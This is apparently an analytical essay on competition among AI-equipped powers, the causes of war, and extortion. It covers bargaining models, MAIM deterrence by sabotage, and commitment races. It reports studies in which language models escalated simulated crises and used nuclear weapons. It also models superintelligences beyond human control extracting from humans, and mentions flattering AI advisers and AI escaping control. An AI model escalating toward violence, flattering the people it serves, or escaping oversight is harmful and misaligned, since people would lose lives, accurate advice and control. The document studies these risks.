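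Cold War rivalry also held the civil rights movement back. The State Department withheld passports from Paul Robeson and W. E. B. Du Bois, two prominent Black critics who spoke abroad about American racism. The historian Carol Anderson argues in *Eyes Off the Prize* (2003) that anti-communism pushed the NAACP, the main civil rights organisation, to give up a broader campaign that included economic rights. Dudziak finds that concern for the country's image favoured formal legal changes, which foreigners could easily see, over changes in how people lived.

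### Divided Europe and its critics

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe advanced because no one ruled all of it. In his account, the fall of the Roman Empire and the failure of every later attempt to replace it made modern economic growth possible. China's rulers repeatedly reunited most of their region, while European states had to compete with one another for centuries.

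In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr adds that political division would have helped Europe much less if ideas had not crossed borders. Scholars across Europe wrote to each other, read the same books and competed for reputation among their peers. Rulers competed for famous scholars, and a thinker in trouble with one government could move or publish elsewhere. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo, for example, he published his last major book in the Dutch city of Leiden.

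Other historians give division less credit. Kenneth Pomeranz argues in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China kept pace with those of Europe until the eighteenth century, and that Britain then pulled ahead largely because of accessible coal and land in the Americas. India was also divided for long periods but had no industrial revolution. Ko, Koyama and Sng find in *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018) that unity let China tax its people more lightly and helped its population grow faster in peacetime, but left it more vulnerable to occasional disasters.

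Even if Scheidel and Mokyr are right, they mainly explain wealth and knowledge, which don't automatically bring moral progress. The same divided Europe ran the Atlantic slave trade for centuries, and when Britain turned against the trade, its rivals did not simply follow its example. Philip Hoffman argues in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that constant warfare among European rulers made them exceptionally good at gunpowder technology, which they then used to conquer other peoples. European history is therefore good evidence that competing states can learn quickly, but weaker evidence that they improve morally.

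### Rival superintelligences and the freedom to leave

Competition might improve how the powerful behave even if they learn nothing about morality. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models superintelligent systems that do not value human welfare and are too strong for any government to punish. Each controls its own territory and cannot take anything from the others'. Humans produce something the systems want, such as zinc.

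In each period, a system can buy the zinc, steal all of it, or "skim", which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay. It never buys, because taking is cheaper. If it steals everything, people permanently move part of their production to a rival's territory. So the system must choose between one large theft followed by smaller takings and a steady, moderate income from skimming.

Suppose stealing brings in 100 once and 40 in every later period, while skimming brings in 60 every time. The system gains 40 now by stealing but loses 20 in each later period. In general, if stealing yields *S* at first and *s* afterwards, and skimming yields *T*, the system skims when

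δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*),

where δ is how much it values a unit in the next period compared with a unit now. In the example, it skims if δ is at least two thirds. If more people can leave, so that it would collect only 20 after a theft, it needs a δ of only one half. But if so few can leave that it would still collect 60 or more, then no amount of patience will make it hold back.

The result also depends on Thompson's assumption that the rival system people flee to will steal less, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If the systems collude, or if people cannot move, this protection disappears.

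People who are trapped may still have some protection. A single dominant system would have what the economist Mancur Olson called an "encompassing interest" in its subjects, because it would earn less if they stopped producing. Thompson finds that such a system taxes people instead of robbing them under the same condition on δ, except that the later loss from robbing them comes from people working less. He expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

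In the equations, competition clearly reduces people's losses when the systems are impatient. People who can leave suffer the full loss once and a smaller loss in each later period, while trapped people suffer the full loss every period. When the systems are patient, the model uses the same symbol for people's loss under skimming and under taxation, so the claim that patient rivals treat people better than a patient monopolist relies on Thompson's verbal argument that rivals would compete by taking less.

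Both results require humans to produce something worth preserving. Thompson argues that a superintelligence would leave simple work to people because it could use its computing power for harder tasks. The argument fails if the system could get more from the land and energy people use than from the people themselves. Powers with human rulers face the same problem, since a government that relies on its workers loses income when they leave, but one whose AI does nearly all the work may lose almost nothing. People could then still leave to escape bad treatment, but the threat of their leaving would no longer give rulers much reason to improve.

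### How many people need to argue

Forethought considers how powerholders with different views might help one another reflect on their values by challenging each other as equals. Someone who seized sole control of the world could end up surrounded by people who depended on him entirely and would not dare to argue. A small group whose members already agreed would have much the same problem. Forethought expects most of the benefit of such challenges to come from moving from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, or from one ideologically uniform group to several.

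The benefit depends on whether the powerholders talk to each other. If each instead retreats into a circle of loyal friends and flattering AI systems, five dictators may reflect little better than one. Rival rulers often have little contact. No American president met a Soviet leader between the Potsdam conference of 1945 and the Geneva summit of 1955, although their governments exchanged plenty of criticism.

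Having more powerholders also makes it more likely that one of them holds a rare view containing an important insight. For example, perhaps most moral views are mainly about consciousness and leave out some quite different kind of good. A powerholder who cared about that good could use AI to develop the strongest version of the view and then try to persuade the others. People without power could also argue for the view, but they might lack the computing resources to develop it or be afraid to press it on people whose goodwill they needed.

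A few unusually curious powerholders could replace many such champions. Forethought imagines "superreflectors", who would tell their AI systems to build the best case for every known moral view and to invent millions of new views. It guesses that between one in ten and one in 10,000 people are superreflectors. At the higher rate, a group of five powerholders has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one, and a group of ten has a 65 per cent chance. At the lower rate, the chance keeps rising substantially up to about 10,000 powerholders, so Forethought doesn't count gains beyond that number.

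No direct evidence supports these numbers. The claim that a person reflects less well when nobody can contradict him is more plausible than any particular estimate of how many critics he needs. Here too, the number of individual powerholders matters, not the number of states.

### Copying what wins

Powers that watch each other for ideas have the strongest reason to copy whatever makes a rival strong. After 1868 Japan's new government studied Europe and the United States and adopted their models for schools, courts and armed forces. It also acquired a colonial empire, as the leading powers of the time had done. Competition of this kind rewards a humane practice if it also makes a country richer or safer, and it can reward a cruel practice for the same reason. (Whether competition eventually selects for the worst values is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

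The philosophical dispute is about which practices will make powers strong in future. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill (2025) suggested that a world that only narrowly avoids catastrophe is likely to be poorly coordinated, and so to have a worse future. A reader writing as Larks objected that competition between individuals, scientists, companies and countries has been one of the most beneficial forces in history. Larks thought a single all-powerful state might make survival more likely but leave people with less worth surviving for.

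Another reader, David Mathers, thought this claim was too vague to test. He also pointed out that companies in a market coordinate a great deal internally and depend on a stable legal system. Larks replied that the dispute was about competition between large groups, whatever happened inside them, and Mathers accepted the point.

MacAskill agreed with much of the historical claim but doubted that it carries over to a world with advanced AI. Liberal democracies have outperformed other societies partly because they were good at producing science and economic growth. He does not expect good societies to keep this advantage over bad ones. If every power's AI can make discoveries, a dictatorship need not tolerate free inquiry to keep up. Liberal institutions also helped people with very different aims live together, but future rulers may be able to design beings who share their aims.

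He also questions how well present societies have done, since they treat animals badly and take risks with human survival. He thinks more centralised societies might have done better.

Finally, MacAskill argued that a single decision-maker may offer a better chance of a good future if the future's value depends on getting several things right at once. Suppose the future has no value unless two things both go well, and each has an even chance. Both go well 25 per cent of the time if different groups decide them independently, but 50 per cent of the time if one decision-maker gets either both right or both wrong. The gain disappears if a decision-maker who is right about one is no more likely to be right about the other. MacAskill said he felt torn about centralisation but still leaned towards a liberal, decentralised world.

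### Whether honest argument survives

MacAskill had elsewhere given three reasons to fear that AI could help someone become a global dictator. The dictator would probably have worse values than is ideal, would have nobody left to trade with, and would rule a world where public argument no longer improved people's moral views. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, questioned all three. He suggested that an AI-enabled takeover may depend more on technical foresight and less on cruelty and political manoeuvring than past takeovers did, so the winner's values need not be worse than average. In his view, a wise ruler could also set up new ways to test his own moral views with the help of AI.

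Dai expects AI-made persuasion to displace honest debate even if many powers remain, though he accepts that decentralisation and competition seem to have been better for moral progress in the past. Developers train AI with huge amounts of data and quick feedback, but philosophy offers little of either. AI may therefore improve faster at producing convincing arguments than at producing sound ones. Rivals would then design their criticism to persuade, and listeners would have no reliable way to tell when it was right.

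He sees deeper obstacles too. Philosophers who have read the same arguments often reach different conclusions, so there is no agreed way to decide which ideas win. He also thinks people adopt moral views partly to gain status and rarely admit it, because admitting it would lower their status. If he is right, competition for reputation may spread views that impress an audience, whether or not they are sound.

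One reader replied to Dai that AI could greatly speed up work on such problems, so a pause in its development might be ten times as useful later, when AI could help more. Dai answered that an early pause need not rule out a later one, and that without an early pause, AI may speed up science and the manipulation of people more than philosophy. Another reader suggested handing philosophical questions over to AI, since the best systems already reason about them better than most political leaders. Dai replied that AI systems could give very different answers to different people.

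He also acknowledges, against his own position, that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because science must often wait for experimental results. Nobody yet knows which it will speed up more. His argument about persuasion mainly weakens the claim that several powers would correct one another's moral mistakes just by staying in contact. It gives no reason to expect a dictator to reason well, since the same flattering systems could advise the dictator.

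A power can cut off its people's contact with rival societies. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after more than two and a half million people had left for the West, but it could not keep out West German television. A power with advanced AI could monitor every border crossing, filter foreign messages, and give each citizen an AI adviser trained to defend the official view. Its people could then neither leave nor compare their lives with those of foreigners, and only their rulers could still learn from other powers.

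## Why AI-equipped powers might fight

Powers that close their borders to people and ideas can still live in peace. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states so often fail to do so. War is costly and both sides know this beforehand, so both would be better off agreeing in advance to whatever the war would settle. An explanation of war must therefore show not only that each side expected to gain from fighting, but also what stopped them from making a deal that both preferred.

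### The bargaining range

Two powers, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war costs A c_A and B c_B. Fighting is then worth *p* − c_A to A and 1 − *p* − c_B to B, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives A a share between

*p* − c_A and *p* + c_B.

If A and B are equally likely to win a war, and each would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting, both do better with any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 than with war. The width of that range is the sum of their losses from fighting.

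Fearon measures these losses relative to the value of winning, so the same destruction counts for less when more is at stake. Advanced AI could also reduce the losses themselves. If two sides had even odds of winning, and machines did the fighting and repaired the damage, each side's loss might fall to 0.02 of the prize's value. Both sides would then prefer a peaceful split to war only if each got between 0.48 and 0.52 of the prize. Deadlier weapons would increase the losses. At the same odds, a one-in-five chance that the war ruins the prize for everyone gives each side an expected loss of 0.1.

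Leaders may overlook some of a war's harm when they enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer. Fearon's model leaves out such leaders, although he thinks they matter a great deal in practice.

Rational powers can fail to reach a deal they would all prefer to war because they hide what they know or cannot commit to keeping the deal. Fearon also considers a third explanation, that they cannot divide what they are fighting over, but finds it less convincing.

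### Hidden strength and hidden resolve

If A and B each believe they have a 65 per cent chance of winning, each will demand a share of at least 55 per cent, and no division can satisfy both. Fearon argues that two rational powers with the same information would make the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not.

Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. But it could not easily correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

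Powers also hide how much they are willing to suffer. Suppose the odds are even and A's cost is 0.1, but A knows only that B's cost is between 0 and 0.3, with every value equally likely. A can make one final demand. It could safely ask for 0.5, but by Fearon's formula it does best to ask for 0.6, which B will reject if its cost is below 0.1. A therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of a war that both could have avoided. B cannot prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high.

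AI could remove some of this uncertainty. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders became less confident of military success because an enemy stood firm in a crisis. This suggests that leaders often misjudge wars because wars are complicated. If so, good forecasting systems could help both sides. AI could also search satellite images and shipping records for hidden forces.

However, AI gives powers new things to hide. Satellite photographs can reveal missile silos but not what a trained model can do. Cyberweapons are an extreme case of Japan's problem. If an attack relies on an undiscovered flaw in the enemy's software, the enemy can repair the flaw as soon as the attacker proves it exists. A ruler whose AI advisers flatter him may also enter a crisis as confident as the Tsar was.

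### Promises that cannot bind

Even powers with no secrets may fight if the balance of power between them is about to change. Suppose B is building an AI system that will reduce A's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.1, and that war would lose each side the equivalent of 0.1 of the resources at stake. A can expect 0.4 from fighting now. Once the system is ready, B will concede at most 0.2, because it would rather fight than give up more. B could promise A half of everything for ever, which both would prefer to war now. But B will have no reason to keep that promise later, and nobody can force it to.

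B could try to pay in advance by letting A have everything until the system is ready. If the waiting time accounts for a tenth of all the value at stake, A ends up with at most 0.28 (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), still less than the 0.4 it needs. A could accept only if the waiting time accounted for at least a quarter of the value. But it accounts for almost none of the value to a power that cares as much about each of the next million years as about each year of the next decade.

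Political scientists call an attack by a declining power on a rising rival a preventive war. Fearon stresses that the declining power fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 feared growing Russian power in this way. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

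Rapid change makes the problem worse. If A's chances fall slightly each year, B may be able to offset each year's loss with concessions that year, provided A cares enough about the near future. If AI improves itself within months, B has no time to do this.

B can also give up part of its advantage. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by limiting or handing over the sources of its new strength, and that European states sometimes let their rivals take territory as compensation. B might share its model with A, or let A hold some of the computers that run it. If this kept A's chance of winning at 0.3 or above, B could still be willing to concede 0.4, and A would have less reason to attack. The AI treaty enforcer that MacAskill imagines would hold B to its promise directly, if both powers could verify the enforcer (see the section on agreements).

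A large advantage for whoever attacks first causes a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If the attacker wins 65 per cent of the time, attacking is worth 0.55 to either power after subtracting the losses from war, and no division gives both that much. If the attacker wins 55 per cent of the time, both powers can accept any division that gives each of them between 0.45 and 0.55.

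Fearon doubts that this problem alone has caused many wars. European states had the same military technology before July 1914 and were at peace. But a narrower bargaining range makes other mistakes more likely to lead to war. Cyberattacks on data centres could favour the attacker, while hidden spare copies of an AI system would favour the defender, and nobody yet knows which effect will be stronger.

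Some concessions also make the next demand harder to resist. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few small islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Similarly, a power that gives up chip factories or launch sites in a settlement will be weaker in the next dispute.

### Stakes that cannot be divided

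Fearon doubts that disputes over something indivisible, such as a throne, leave no room for compromise. States can pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian war of 1870 grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Nobody proposed that the two princes take turns, because the idea would have been unacceptable at home. Fearon concludes that domestic politics is often the real obstacle.

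Distant galaxies are easy to divide, but only one power can be the first to build superintelligence. Several powers could instead build it together and share control, or draw lots for sole control. A lottery would give each power a chance of winning, but the losers would have to stand aside while the winner became strong enough to ignore every other promise it had made. The powers would again face the problem of promises that no one can enforce.

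AI might find compromises that human negotiators miss, but this would help less when one power objects morally to what another is doing. If one power believes that another is torturing digital minds, it may reject any agreement that lets the other continue, even on a smaller scale.

### Values and the willingness to gamble

Fearon's result assumes that powers do not like gambling for its own sake. The table shows how the range changes with what both powers value. It assumes that each side is equally likely to win and that the harm each side suffers from war equals a tenth of what total victory is worth to it.

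| What each power values | Least that A accepts | Most that B lets A have |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of its share | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Its share | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Its share minus its rival's share | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| The square of its share | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Two powers with linear values still have peaceful divisions that both prefer to war, but far fewer than two powers with diminishing values. Linear values can also make the ruin of many cities on Earth seem a small loss to a power that mainly wants galaxies. Such a power would still fear a war that might kill everyone or let AI systems escape human control, since it would then lose the galaxies too.

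Moral conviction can narrow the range further. In the third row, each power thinks its rival's use of resources is as bad as its own is good. Every unit that changes hands then matters twice as much, while the losses from war stay the same, so the range is half as wide.

The last row describes powers that think partial success is worth little. Each values half of everything only a quarter as much as total victory, so it prefers a 50% chance of winning everything to an equal split, and no division satisfies both powers. Fearon compares such leaders to compulsive gamblers. He doubts that there have been many, and names Hitler as a possible exception.

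People who are sure that God or history is on their side may also overestimate their chances of winning. But conviction can favour peace too, because a power that considers all killing wrong will treat enemy deaths, as well as its own, as a reason not to fight.

### A race that invites attack

Some Americans want their government to build superintelligence before its rivals do, in a project modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for such a project also show why it would be dangerous. The project's supporters assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument.

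The advantage would be decisive only if military capability jumped quickly, because other states could keep up with gradual progress. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, which protects a state because it can strike back after an attack. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose this protection would have strong reasons to attack the project before it succeeded. It might strike data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope to keep the war limited.

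Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways to race without running this risk. Rivals might not realise what is at stake, but that contradicts one of the assumptions behind the race. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Rivals might hold back from attacking because they expect to win, but then the United States cannot be sure of winning.

Even if a state avoids war, it could lose control of its AI, or the people running the project could become too powerful for democratic institutions to restrain. Because of these risks, Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers joint restraint and races only if it expects others to. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* instead treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is about how dangerous it is to race alone. If a safe victory is worth 1, joint restraint 0.5 and a disaster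 0, a state that trusts its rival to hold back should race unless racing carries more than a 50% chance of disaster.

The argument does not show that superintelligence would provide a decisive advantage. If progress is gradual, there is less reason to race or to attack. Attacking a nuclear power is also extremely dangerous, and Katzke and Futerman accept that full nuclear retaliation would threaten the attacker as seriously as losing the race. They believe that inspectors could verify a ban because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This seems doubtful if companies build the most capable systems in the same data centres that serve their customers.

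### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states' willingness to attack rival AI projects could keep the peace. They expect states to disable any project that threatens to leave them far behind, and call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state would begin with covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

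In the earlier example, A fought because B's new system would reduce A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.1. If A can easily disable the system, it can protect its position without a full war. If B expects A to do this, B has little reason to start building the system. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that mutual deterrence would lead both sides to slow down, whereas a race makes both speed up.

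*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that this works only if each side can see what the other is doing and can stop it. The paper gives several precedents, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks by the United States and Israel on Iran's. It also mentions American cyber sabotage of North Korea, which has nuclear weapons nonetheless. An AI project could be harder to watch than a nuclear one, because much of its progress may come from better algorithms running on computers that the state already has.

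*Against racing to AGI* warns that better surveillance and cyber defence could make covert sabotage impossible. States could then stop a rival's project only with missiles, which would make the standoff much more dangerous. To preserve MAIM, a state would therefore have to leave its own projects partly open to sabotage, which would also make them easier for criminals to attack.

Powers could also attack by mistake. Suppose two powers watch each other, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of mistaking an ordinary project for a forbidden one and attacking. The chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years is about 33 per cent. If the target cannot tell whether the attack was a warning or the start of a war, it may respond as if it were at war.

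### Peace through trade

Trade gives rivals more to lose from war. Suppose A and B have even odds of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. If each also gains 0.1 from trade that the war would end, the bargaining range widens from 0.4–0.6 to 0.3–0.7.

Trade can also make a preventive war less attractive. Once B's system has reduced A's chance of winning to 0.1, B will concede a share of up to 0.3. With the 0.1 it gains from trade, A could then get up to 0.4, the same as it expects from fighting now. But A gets that much only if B concedes the full 0.3, and B could use its strength to demand more.

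Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that modern economies depended on each other so much that conquest no longer paid. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war four years later, which shows that trade may be too weak to prevent a war even if Angell was right about conquest. Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade promotes peace only while states expect it to continue. A state that depends on foreign oil and expects to lose access may fight to secure a supply, as Japan did in 1941.

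Advanced AI could reduce ordinary trade if each power could make almost everything at home. Moral trade might then matter more. If A wants the Milky Way and B wants as many galaxies as possible, as in Forethought's example, a peaceful division gives each nearly everything it wants. At even odds, a war would give each only about half as much on average, even before counting the damage. Two rivals who want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes have much less to gain from peace. But A and B must still trust each other to keep the deal when one becomes stronger.

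### War games played by language models

Researchers have begun to test how AI systems behave in simulated conflicts. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in games where eight imaginary countries interacted over 14 simulated days. In each game, copies of one model ran all the countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits and disarmament to nuclear attack. Each model played each of three scenarios ten times.

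All five models escalated at least at first, often suddenly, and tended to build up their armed forces even when nobody had attacked. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.2 per cent of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training in about 7 per cent. These models are now old, and Rivera and colleagues presented the study as a proof of concept. The study's main lasting result is that models given the same situation behaved very differently.

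In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

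Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games and threatened nuclear strikes on the enemy's homeland in 76 per cent. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its level of force only 25 per cent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

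Deadlines made a large difference. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline but won six of eight with one. It had usually shown restraint when it had plenty of time, but became willing to use nuclear weapons when the alternative was certain defeat. A safety test without time pressure could therefore miss how a model behaves in an urgent crisis. Payne acknowledges that the games do not fully separate the effect of deadlines from other differences between the scenarios.

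The rules also encouraged escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Fearon's puzzle assumes that both sides prefer some peaceful settlement to war. Payne's scoring had no such settlement because one side's gain was always the other's loss, so the games cannot show whether the models would have found one.

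Payne also built in random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one. An online essay, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises this rule. Accidents caused two of the three all-out wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

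Other experiments suggest that such results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war for several turns. Earlier studies had led League and Dawson to expect more escalation, so they raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a contest over an imaginary resource and changed only the language of the prompt. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The benchmark paper also cites research in which models changed their decisions when researchers reworded a prompt or ran it again.

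Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. But the experts also knew they were playing a game, so their choices may not match what they would do in a real crisis.

No government in these experiments handed real weapons to an AI. Payne told Axios that militaries already use AI to advise human strategists and that he expects them to do so more (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). The games are better evidence about AI advisers than about AI control of weapons. They show that an adviser's recommendation may depend on a deadline or the wording of a question, and that its user may not notice this influence. They provide little evidence about the superintelligent systems that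 future powers might use, or about how often such powers would go to war.

### What a war could do to the long run

If humanity survives a war, the harm that lasts over millions of years would come from losses that economic growth cannot restore and from changes in who holds power. Wealth could be rebuilt much sooner. If the war destroyed nine tenths of the world's wealth and the survivors' economy then grew by 3 per cent a year, they would recover the loss in about 78 years.

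War can permanently remove options. Destroyed cultures and extinct species may leave too little behind for anyone to recreate them. If a defeated society disappears, its moral ideas and its chance to trade with others are lost too. Fighting in orbit could leave debris that makes spaceflight dangerous for generations, although a society with advanced AI might be able to clear it. Survivors might also no longer trust each other enough to agree on how to share space before someone begins to claim it.

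Institutions created for war can outlast it. The economic historian Robert Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grew during wars and other emergencies and afterwards gave up only part of its new power. The United States began deducting income tax directly from most wages in 1943, for example, and still does. Surveillance or secrecy that became permanent after a war would do more harm than a method of collecting tax. AI systems trained to enforce wartime rules might keep enforcing them indefinitely.

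Some wars have led to better institutions. In *Forged Through Fire* (2017), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue that rulers sometimes gave people political rights because they needed them as soldiers. But a power with an automated army could fight a long war without depending on its people's consent, so it would not need to give them rights in return.

The victor might also decide what happens to everyone else. After 1945 the Western Allies helped establish a democracy in West Germany, while the Soviet Union imposed a dictatorship in the east. East Germans overthrew their dictatorship in 1989, after the Soviet Union was no longer willing to defend it by force. If a victor used AI to make its rule permanent, as MacAskill fears, its subjects might never get a chance to overthrow it.

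## Threats and extortion

A power that can do serious harm may get what it wants without a war by threatening that harm. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about cruelty to animals and Alice does not care at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he does not value.

### How a threat differs from a trade

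Suppose Bob would rate the world at 100 if Alice did not exist. She threatens to cause suffering that he counts as a loss of 30 unless he makes a concession that he counts as a loss of 20. She would lose 5 herself by carrying out the threat. If Bob gives in, he is left with 80. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he is left with 70. Either way he is worse off than if she could not threaten him, whereas in a moral trade he could refuse and keep what he had.

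Moral trade and extortion can look the same from the outside and differ only in one party's motives. If Alice runs cruel farms because she likes cheap meat, and Bob pays her to close them, they have made a moral trade. If she opens the farms only because she knows Bob will pay her to close them, she is extorting him.

Moral concern can make a power easier to extort. If a power cares about suffering everywhere, its rivals can threaten to cause suffering in places it cannot defend, whereas a power that cares only about its own territory can fortify it. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves. They could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

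### Why better contracts make better threats

Once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by spending 5 to hurt him, so he may doubt that she will do it. But before he answers, she could hand the decision to an AI system that must carry out the threat if he refuses, and let him inspect that system. The binding contracts that would let powers rely on each other's promises would also make her threat believable.

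Good models of its rivals help a power both to trade with them and to extort them, because either way it needs to know what they care about and what they would give up for it. AI negotiators that can easily search for bargains can search for threats just as easily.

Some commitments depend on what the other side has committed to. The April 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of an AI that promises to cooperate only with those who have made the same promise. This would solve a prisoner's dilemma, but it would not settle who gets the larger share.

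*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time on behalf of their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both employers get 0. Each employer may expect the other's program to give way to one that always chooses its own employer's preferred slot. If both therefore submit programs that always do so, no meeting takes place, even though the programs can read each other's code, because neither program's choice depends on what it reads.

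### Commitment races

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that such incentives could make agents race to make binding commitments. He considers agents who judge every act only by its expected consequences. They make threats whenever they expect to gain, and they give in whenever they expect resisting to be worse, even if the other side deliberately created the situation. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do.

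In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, because the other must then either swerve or crash. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if neither does. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 5.

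Suppose a power cannot see whether its rival has committed itself to driving on, and puts the chance that it has at *q*. Committing yields 5 − 14*q* on average and swerving yields 3 − 2*q*, so committing is better if *q* is less than one in six. If both powers put the chance below that, both commit and each gets −9.

Kokotajlo stresses that going first depends on what each side knows rather than on clock time. An agent that learns of its rival's commitment before making its own has to adapt to it. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it knows little, although all would benefit from learning more first.

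The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how two AI systems could clash because they cannot check each other's commitments in time. Each binds a successor to demand 60 per cent of a disputed resource before it can see that the other has done the same. They could add a clause that withdraws the demand if it is incompatible with the other side's. But a rival who knew about the clause could exploit it by demanding more, so each may prefer to leave it out.

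Even commitments meant for self-defence can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that resolve to punish bullies severely but disagree about what counts as bullying. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

Suppose two powers are dividing 100 galaxies and will get nothing without a deal. One values galaxies linearly, and the other values them at the square root of their number. The Nash solution gives the linear power 66.7 galaxies, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8 and its rival 38.2. If the linear power insists on 66.7 and its rival on 38.2, their demands exceed the total by about five galaxies, and they may go to war over the difference.

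### What executed threats cost

Let *f* be the fraction of all resources that goes into executed threats, and suppose each unit spent this way does as much harm as *k* units spent well do good. If the future is worth 1 when everyone spends everything well, its value is

(1 − *f*) − *kf*,

which reaches zero at *f* = 1/(1 + *k*).

| Harm compared with good (*k*) | Fraction that cancels all value | Value left if the fraction is 0.5% |
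|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.99 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 999 | 0.1% | −4.00 |

Forethought gives two main reasons why *k* could be large. Some moral views give bad things more weight than good ones, and some bad things may take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them.

Even a small chance of executed threats can matter. Suppose resources spent on executed threats do *k* = 99 times as much harm as the same resources would do good if used well, and a future with no executed threats is worth 1. If there is a 10 per cent chance that 5 per cent of resources go into executed threats, and otherwise none do, the bad case is worth −4 and the expected value is 0.5, half of what it would be without the risk.

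These calculations assume linear values. Forethought also considers views on which value has an upper limit. On these views, it matters whether the bad is subtracted from the good before the limit applies. Suppose a future contains 1,000 units of good and 10 of bad, and 500 units of good are enough to reach the limit. If the bad is subtracted first, 990 units remain and the future is still as good as possible. But if bad things have their own limit, equally far below zero, and 10 units are enough to reach it, the total value is zero.

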